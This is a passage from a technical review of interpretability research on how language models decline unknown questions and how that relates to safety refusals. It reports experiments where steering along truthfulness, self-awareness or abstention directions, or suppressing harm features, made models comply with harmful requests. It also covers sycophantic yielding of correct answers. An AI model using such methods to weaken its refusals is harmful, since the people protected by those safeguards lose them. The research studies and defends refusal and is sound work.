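Kazei estimated Qwen3-1.7B's direction for these refusals in six ways. Four of the estimates separate the hidden states of refusals from those of wrong answers. Three are probes: one trained on all the questions, one on later-event questions only, and one on hidden states before the model's final rescaling. The fourth is the difference in means. The pairwise cosines between these four range from 0.33 to 0.59.

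The other two relate to the words the model produces. One is a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes "As", and the other is a direction that Kazei optimised to make refusal openings more likely. Their cosine similarity is 0.64 with each other, but only 0.09 to 0.27 with the first four.

Steering along the two output-based directions has a stronger effect. The table shows how often steering at different strengths made the model begin its response like a refusal on 201 questions it had answered wrongly.

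| Direction | Push of 0.12 | Push of 0.30 | Push of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 92% |
| Autoencoder feature | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Optimised for refusal openings | 54% | 100% | 100% |

The probe is the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.944 compared with 0.895 for the autoencoder feature. The optimised direction has an advantage partly because this test counts the openings that Kazei optimised it to produce. On the stricter measure of whether the whole reply was a refusal, all three directions levelled off at about 30%.

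Kazei did not test whether any of the six overlaps with the direction for safety refusal. A single cosine would be weak evidence, because estimates of the direction for the same behaviour in the same model differ by nearly as much as the published cosines between the directions for not knowing and for refusing harmful requests.

### Pushing the correctness direction

Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B along its correctness direction at layer 18, again using 30 correct and 30 wrong answers. The strongest steering fixed 17% of the wrong answers, whether it was towards "correct" or "incorrect". In both cases, 17 to 20% of the originally correct answers were no longer correct. The model refused in 0 to 17% of replies, with no relation to steering strength.

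The few answers that improved came mostly from the same handful of questions. The model was already close to the right answer on these, so any disturbance could change its reply.

Steering produced no new refusals even though refusals helped define the correctness direction, making up 27% of the answers in the "incorrect" group. The correctness direction was also only 56 degrees from a direction separating refusals from correct answers at the same layer, measured after Kazei reduced the hidden states to 16 dimensions.

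Still, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 30 questions, and treating the two pushes as independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates of 17% is

√(2 × 0.17 × 0.83/30) ≈ 0.10

so a true difference of nearly 20 points could have gone undetected. Kazei also used a probe's weights, which often steer less well than a difference in means, and pushed ten layers earlier than in the refusal experiment.

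The choice of model matters even more. Qwen3-1.7B has a weak correctness signal, and in this dataset it refused only questions about recent events. Making a model less sure of an answer can cause a refusal only if the model tends to refuse when unsure. Llama 3.2 3B would be a better test because its correctness signal is stronger and it refuses far more often when it doesn't know the answer, but Kazei did not steer Llama's correctness direction.

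In a larger test, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering along a correctness direction changed the share of correct answers on 617 TruthfulQA questions by 9.1 points, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction. The test scored answers roughly, by the words they shared with lists of correct and incorrect answers. TruthfulQA may also be easier to steer on than ordinary trivia, because a model may have learned both the myth and the truth, and steering could favour one over the other but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

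A confidence signal had a much larger effect on declining in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Gemma 3 27B could choose an answer or abstain, and steering it from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. But "confidence" here meant

margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in abstaining

Suppose the model gives its best answer a confidence of 0.4 on two questions, but gives abstaining 0.1 on one and 0.5 on the other. The margins are 0.3 and −0.1, so the questions could fall into opposite groups even though the model is equally confident in both answers. The direction therefore reflects the choice to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. A direction computed from answer confidence alone would be a cleaner test of whether uncertainty causes declining.

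### Verbal uncertainty

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) steered how much doubt a model expresses in words. They define *verbal uncertainty* as 1 minus the probability that a listener would assign to a claim after hearing the answer. If the question is which city is England's 29th largest, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

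To find the direction, Ji and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trivia questions and told them to hedge when unsure. A larger Llama model scored the doubt in several answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the scores for each question. They then took the mean hidden state at the last token for questions averaging at least 0.9 and subtracted the mean for questions averaging 0.05 or below.

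Adding this direction made the answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them less doubtful. Directions from three trivia datasets were very similar in the middle and later layers, and the one from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. In contrast, correctness directions from different datasets are often nearly perpendicular.

The consistency may partly reflect declining. The scoring rule assigns the highest possible doubt to any reply that declines to answer. Ji and colleagues also note that, in their normal output, the models rarely express doubt while still giving an answer. The high-doubt group therefore probably consists mostly of replies that decline, although the instruction to hedge may have added some tentative answers.

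Verbal uncertainty is only moderately related to semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Consistent abstentions, which have high verbal uncertainty but almost no semantic entropy, probably explain much of this drop. For example, Llama declined in all ten samples when asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding. It declined this consistently on 1.4% of questions in TriviaQA, 3.2% in NQ-Open and 31.0% in PopQA.

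### What steering doubt does to the answers

Ji and colleagues used the direction to make a model sound less certain when its answers vary. When a detector flagged a likely hallucination, they pushed by

m = H / ln N − verbal uncertainty

where H is the semantic entropy and N is the number of sampled answers, so the first term runs from 0 to 1. They did not push when m was negative, and they set an upper limit for each model. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the entropy was 0.90 nats from ten answers, which gives 0.39. If the model states its answer with a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, the push is 0.29. A consistent abstention gets no push.

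The table shows the effect as percentages of all questions, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Correct answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
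| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Every model declined more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. About two thirds of that fall came from fewer wrong answers overall, and the rest from wrong answers that the model now hedged. On balance, about one in four of Llama-3.1-8B's new refusals replaced a correct answer, compared with one in seven for Mistral and Qwen.

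In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, stronger steering changed the model's response from hedging to declining. The model was asked which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East River. At a steering strength of 0.14, it said it was uncertain but still correctly named the Harlem River. At 1.4, it said it was unable to verify the river's name.

Some of the improvement comes from disturbing the model in any direction. On TriviaQA, random pushes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the verbal-uncertainty direction lowered it to 19.0%. The direction had a larger advantage on NQ-Open, where it lowered the rate from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random pushes. Ji and colleagues did not report how often random pushes made the model decline.

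Semantic entropy sets only the steering strength in this method, so the results don't show what happens when a model is steered along a semantic-entropy probe. No published experiment appears to do this and measure safety refusal. The effect is hard to predict because confident answers and consistent abstentions both have low semantic entropy. Steering towards high entropy might only make the model's answers more varied.

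Ji and colleagues did not measure safety refusal either. Their method only adds the verbal-uncertainty direction, which probably carries little risk of weakening refusals. Subtracting it to make a model sound more confident could be riskier, since Lim and colleagues broke safety refusal by subtracting an abstention direction.

### Truthfulness and safety refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured safety refusal while making a model more truthful. They first tested two existing methods for increasing truthfulness in Llama-3-8B. Both improved the model's TruthfulQA results but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

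They then learned a single hallucination direction from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the results as they steered the model away from hallucination. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests from two test sets that led to unsafe replies.

| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
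| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Weak steering had little effect on either truthfulness or safety. All steering that raised accuracy by more than two points also made the model refuse much less often.

This doesn't necessarily mean that truthfulness itself conflicts with refusal, because the table has no comparison with random directions of the same size, and strong steering towards other behaviours can also weaken safety. For example, when Li and colleagues steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4% to 42%.

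Other evidence contradicts a simple trade-off between refusal and truthfulness. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed the refusal direction from seven models, TruthfulQA scores fell. If a single axis controlled the trade-off, the scores should have risen.

### Attention heads tied to both behaviours

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention block. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fell. A head's score is

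C = fall for the wrong answer − fall for the right answer

If disabling a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the head's score is 0.4, which means it supports the wrong answer. The researchers used the same method to find heads that support refusals over harmful replies. They report a notable overlap between the two groups of heads, and found that steering towards truthfulness reduced the influence of both groups. Disabling heads from the overlap made the model comply with more harmful requests.

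The overlap is plausible, but the design may exaggerate it. In both tests the model chose between options A and B, so a head that helps with any multiple-choice question could appear in both groups. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the refusal heads on 157 harmful prompts that they had selected because steering towards truthfulness made the model comply. A weaker influence of refusal heads on those prompts is therefore partly a result of the selection. Disabling the shared heads weakened refusal. If the mechanism is shared, it should also have made the model more truthful, but they did not report whether it did.

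### Protecting refusal during training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that training turns down the hallucination heads and affects refusal through the overlap. To prevent this, they used a sparse autoencoder to separate refusal features from hallucination features in the shared heads. They then removed the part of each training update that lay in the space of the refusal features:

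g′ = g − Π(g)

where g is the update and Π(g) is its projection onto that space.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after training on commonsense questions. In the last two columns, 10% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful replies. All three trained versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Training | Commonsense accuracy | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongReject | AdvBench, harmful data added | StrongReject, harmful data added |
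|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | — | — |
| Ordinary | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Random features protected | 81.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Protecting the refusal features preserved nearly all the model's safety without reducing its accuracy on the task. Protecting random features helped much less. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. With harmful training data, protection reduced unsafe replies on AdvBench from 14.0% to zero and on StrongReject from 30.0% to 3.5%.

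The remedy also slightly improved truthfulness, raising Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 34.8% to 36.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a developer can fine-tune a model without losing refusals. However, they did not combine the remedy with steering towards truthfulness, so their results do not show whether it would prevent the large loss of refusals caused by steering.

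### A case where less hallucination went with more refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations while adding a hallucination direction to their hidden states. The added direction is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't need to learn it. They stop adding the direction once training ends.

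Compared with the same training without steering, this reduced the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rate fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination decreased much less and stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

The training data may explain why less hallucination went with more refusal here. When the same three models were trained on sycophantic answers instead, their attack success rates without steering were only 8%, 20% and 48%. The hallucination data therefore seems to have damaged refusal, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted that damage. They did not measure safety when steering the finished models, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Mahmoud and colleagues.

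### Why predicting an error is easier than controlling the reply

Most of the directions that changed how often a model declined were built using refusals or abstention. Kazei contrasted refusals with wrong answers, Ji and colleagues gave refusals the highest doubt score, and the confidence margin in Gemma included the option to abstain. Mahmoud and colleagues learned their direction from the answers they wanted the model to produce or avoid, so that direction also depended on the model's output.

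The wording of the reply explains part of the difference. After the last layer, and leaving aside the model's final rescaling, each word's score is the dot product of the hidden state with a vector e for that word. A push along r̂ therefore changes the score by

m·(r̂·e)

for every question. Refusals open with a few common words, so one direction can promote them all. Correct answers have no such words in common, since "Canberra" is right for one question and wrong for almost every other. No single direction at the last layer can promote the right answer to every question.

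That doesn't explain why steering Qwen towards "incorrect" failed to make it decline, because a low-confidence signal could in principle trigger the common refusal words. Qwen3-1.7B's correctness signal may not affect whether it declines, or the probe's direction may have been a poor way to change that signal.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that a probe's weights are a filter for reading a signal and need not match the direction the hidden state moves when the signal changes. Researchers can instead choose a probe with steering in mind. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions that most affect later computation. The restriction improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Nobody appears to have tried this with a correctness probe and then measured how often the model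 declines.

Several attempts at steering can fail even when a probe predicts a model's errors fairly well. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems to predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. Steering along directions from related probes did not improve the answers, and neither did giving the model extra passes on questions the probe marked as hard.

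The probes were still useful for deciding which answers to keep. When Kirin used a correctness probe to withhold the 30% of answers it scored lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points. Withholding answers this way doesn't change the model's hidden states, so it avoids the risk that steering poses to safety refusals.

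## How does a signal of not knowing become a refusal?

When a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, some signal of this in its hidden states has to raise the score of words such as "I apologize". Steering along a correctness probe's direction hasn't shown how this happens. Researchers have learned more by tracing *circuits*, which are sets of connected model parts that together produce a behaviour.

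### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that separate known names from unknown ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether Gemma 2 could complete facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the rest.

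They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. For known-name features, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name to find those that work for all of them. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the top unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

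Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all the questions in samples of 100 about unknown names, for all four types of name. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, without steering, but made up an answer when the known-name feature was added.

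These pushes were about twice as long as the hidden state, which is enough to disturb a model in many ways. Removing the direction gives better evidence that the model uses it. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts about a name from its last token to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. Some refusals after steering may therefore occur because the model can no longer retrieve the fact.

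A model can recognise a name without having correct facts about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extends the tests beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering also works on this wrong answer.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features lead to a reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped which features raised or lowered others on a single prompt. They tested the map by changing the same features in the original model.

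One prompt asks which sport Michael Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer. Batkin is invented, and the model apologises that it can't find a record of him. The map has three main steps:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The tokens of the name activate "unknown name" features, which activate the "can't answer" features further.
3. The "can't answer" features raise the score of "I", the first word of "I apologize". Features related to sports raise the scores of particular sports, but not by enough.

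If the prompt asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. Both groups suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". So this model declines by default unless the name is familiar. The default may depend on training, since Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default.

The table shows the interventions that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for these two prompts, with the most likely first word after each intervention.

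| Question about | Features changed | Most likely first word |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", opening a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" activated | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" suppressed | "Chess" (88%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed | "Chess" (39%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" activated | "I", opening a refusal (54%) |
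| Jordan | "Unknown name" activated | "Basketball" (99%) |

The last row doesn't fit the map, because activating the "unknown name" features at 20 times their usual maximum should have activated the "can't answer" features and caused a refusal, as the corresponding push did in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the other changes were also far outside the normal range. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is only a partial explanation, and that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The map is a well-tested hypothesis about two prompts, but it is less certain as an account of how the model declines in general.

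### How a harmful request leads to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model refuses a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the danger of mixing them, which activate "harmful request" features. These activate features for the assistant refusing, which promote "I" as the first word of the response. Features for the chat format also contribute.

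The model wrote the advertisement when the features for the danger were suppressed. Suppressing the "harmful request" features instead stopped the refusal but left the information about the danger in place, and the model wrote something closer to a public safety warning. This fits the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in other models.

Both routes need the chat format, and both end by promoting "I" as the first word of the response. It is unclear whether they meet in between, because Lindsey and colleagues traced them in separate graphs. The features they labelled "can't answer" and those they labelled as refusing harmful requests could act separately, or both could act through a common group of features that promotes an apology. The shared first word is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the model learned in training to open most of its refusals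 the same way.

A direct test would be to activate the "known answer" features while the model reads the bleach request. If the model still refused, the signal that switches off "can't answer" would not switch off safety refusals. Suppressing the "can't answer" features on the same request would test whether safety refusals depend on them.

The two routes seem to have formed in a similar way. In both, the model may have learned to detect a reason for declining before it learned to decline for that reason. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, respond mostly to ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, the first stage of training. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that later training connected these features to general "harmful request" features and then to refusal. Similarly, Ferrando and colleagues took their name features from autoencoders trained on the base model, which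 has had no chat training, yet these features control refusals in the chat model.

### Neurons that promote compliance

If signals of not knowing and of harm both feed into a common decision, some parts of the network should affect both kinds of refusal. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report neurons that may do this. They searched six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that are unusually active when a model gives a false answer.

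They first sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron j in a feed-forward block, they measured its contribution while the model wrote the answer:

contribution = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole block‖

They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-Neurons (H for hallucination), and they make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model. Classifiers using these neurons were 70 to 84% accurate on new TriviaQA answers, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers also mostly worked on questions about invented things, but in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy was only 43%, worse than guessing.

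To test the neurons' effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor from 0 to 3. Zero switches the neurons off, and 1 leaves them unchanged. They measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- following false information in the prompt
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- producing harmful content in response to a jailbreak

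All four generally rose as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or 7 to 9 points over the whole range. Compliance didn't rise steadily in every model, and on false premises and jailbreaks it sometimes fell at intermediate factors.

These effects are modest compared with those of Lim and colleagues' abstention direction, but the link between false answers and harmful compliance can't come from refusals in the data used to select the neurons. Gao and colleagues compared only correct answers with wrong ones and left out replies such as "I don't know". Lim and colleagues, by contrast, built their direction partly from questions that the models declined.

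Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, even when complying means being untruthful or unsafe. That is broader than a decision about whether to refuse, because a model that gives up a correct answer under pressure is still answering. The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, so the tendency probably predates chat training. Scaling random neurons by the same factors would help show how much of the change in compliance is specific to these neurons.

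### Three possible arrangements

The evidence from circuits and neurons is compatible with three accounts of how not knowing relates to refusing harmful requests. A single signal could indicate that the model shouldn't answer, whether the reason is ignorance or harm. The model could instead have two entirely separate mechanisms that produce similar wording. Or ignorance and harm could have separate triggers that feed a shared decision to decline.

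| Arrangement | Prediction for cosines | Prediction for steering |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | High wherever the model represents either reason to decline | Weakening either direction weakens both behaviours, and the stated reason depends on the prompt |
| Separate mechanisms, similar wording | Near zero until the last layers, then higher as both promote the same opening words | Weakening one leaves the other intact, though a strong push along either can produce the opening of a refusal |
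| Separate triggers, shared decision | Low between the triggers, higher once the shared decision has formed | Removing a trigger stops only its own kind of refusal, and weakening the decision weakens both |

These predictions concern the mechanisms themselves. Prompts that share a topic or format can raise a cosine under any of the three.

The third arrangement can produce almost any positive cosine. Take the earlier example with perpendicular directions for harm, not knowing and declining, and suppose that each kind of prompt moves the hidden state a units along its own trigger and b units along the declining direction. The two differences in means then have a cosine of

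cos = b² / (a² + b²)

In an early layer, before the decision has formed, b and the cosine are both zero. The cosine is 0.5 when b equals a, and 0.8 when b is twice a. The published cosines all correspond to values of b between 0.23 and 1.94 times a. A single cosine can be evidence against one of the other two arrangements, but it can't rule out this one.

How the cosine changes from layer to layer is more informative. Under the second arrangement, the two directions should become more similar in the last layers, but Son and colleagues found that they become more specialised there. Joad and colleagues found features common to different kinds of refusal, which would fit either of the arrangements that have a shared part.

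Removing an early trigger could show whether refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety share a single signal or have separate triggers. Ferrando and colleagues edited a model so that it can't write along the unknown-name direction. If this model also refused fewer harmful requests, that would favour a shared signal, while no change would make separate triggers more likely. Their published refusal rates count only refusals on grounds of ignorance, so they don't distinguish the two possibilities.

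Steering is also limited as evidence for any of these arrangements because a direction can change a behaviour without being the one the model normally uses to produce it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) make this point in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They tested it in Qwen2.5-7B by disrupting the connections that build up a direction and then restoring only the component along it. For safety refusal, this restored almost all of the lost refusal signal, so the model seems to use that direction. For sycophancy, in a related test, a direction that steers well accounted for only a small part of the natural difference in behaviour. An abstention direction could resemble either case.

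### How a model can register that a question is unanswerable and answer anyway

Even when a model answers an unanswerable question, a probe often detects that the question has no answer. One explanation, based on the Claude circuit, is that "known answer" features can mistakenly switch off the default refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline. The model normally says it can't name a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, but when the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

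In this case the model fails to register properly that it doesn't know the answer, but in other cases the signal is present and has too little effect. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma chat model that tends to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. They had excluded every question the model declined to answer, so the feature partly predicted errors that the model still went on to make. The feature is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

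Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this failure in ten newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. Just before the model writes its first word, they calculated

margin = score of the best word for answering − score of the best word for abstaining

A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. The sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

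Every attention head and feed-forward block adds something to the final hidden state, so the margin is also approximately the sum of their contributions. Suppose the earlier layers contribute +8 and the later layers contribute −5 because the question is unanswerable. The margin is then +3, so the model answers, even though a probe on the later layers could easily detect the −5. If the later layers had contributed −9, the margin would have been −1 and the model would have abstained.

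The measured margins follow this pattern. They separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the margin was zero or higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% in Qwen3.5-9B to 41% in Gemma-3-4B. On unanswerable questions, the contributions pushed towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model abstained. When it did abstain, the margin dropped sharply only in the remaining layers.

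Nguyen and colleagues also identified the components most responsible for the margin, typically about 5% of all components, and sorted them into those that promote answering and those that promote abstaining. They conclude that the first group acts early and the second acts too late and too weakly to reverse the first group's effect. The labels are less convincing given the removal experiments, in which removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more. In those experiments, 32% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3% flipped the other way.

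The sorting method can explain this. It compares a component's contribution on answerable questions with its contribution on unanswerable ones, without considering whether either is positive or negative. A component that contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as promoting answering, even though it only helps the model abstain. The late drop in the margin is therefore better supported than the division of components into two groups with opposite roles.

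Strengthening the abstention components didn't fix the problem, because it mostly moved the threshold for declining. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the components' output by up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32% to 42%. Similarly, steering along the answerability direction made Lavi and colleagues' models decline nearly every question.

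A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the models' own margins did. It wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. So the components contain information about answerability that is lost when the model adds up their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues did not apply the method to harmful requests, where it could show whether the same components also push towards a safety refusal.
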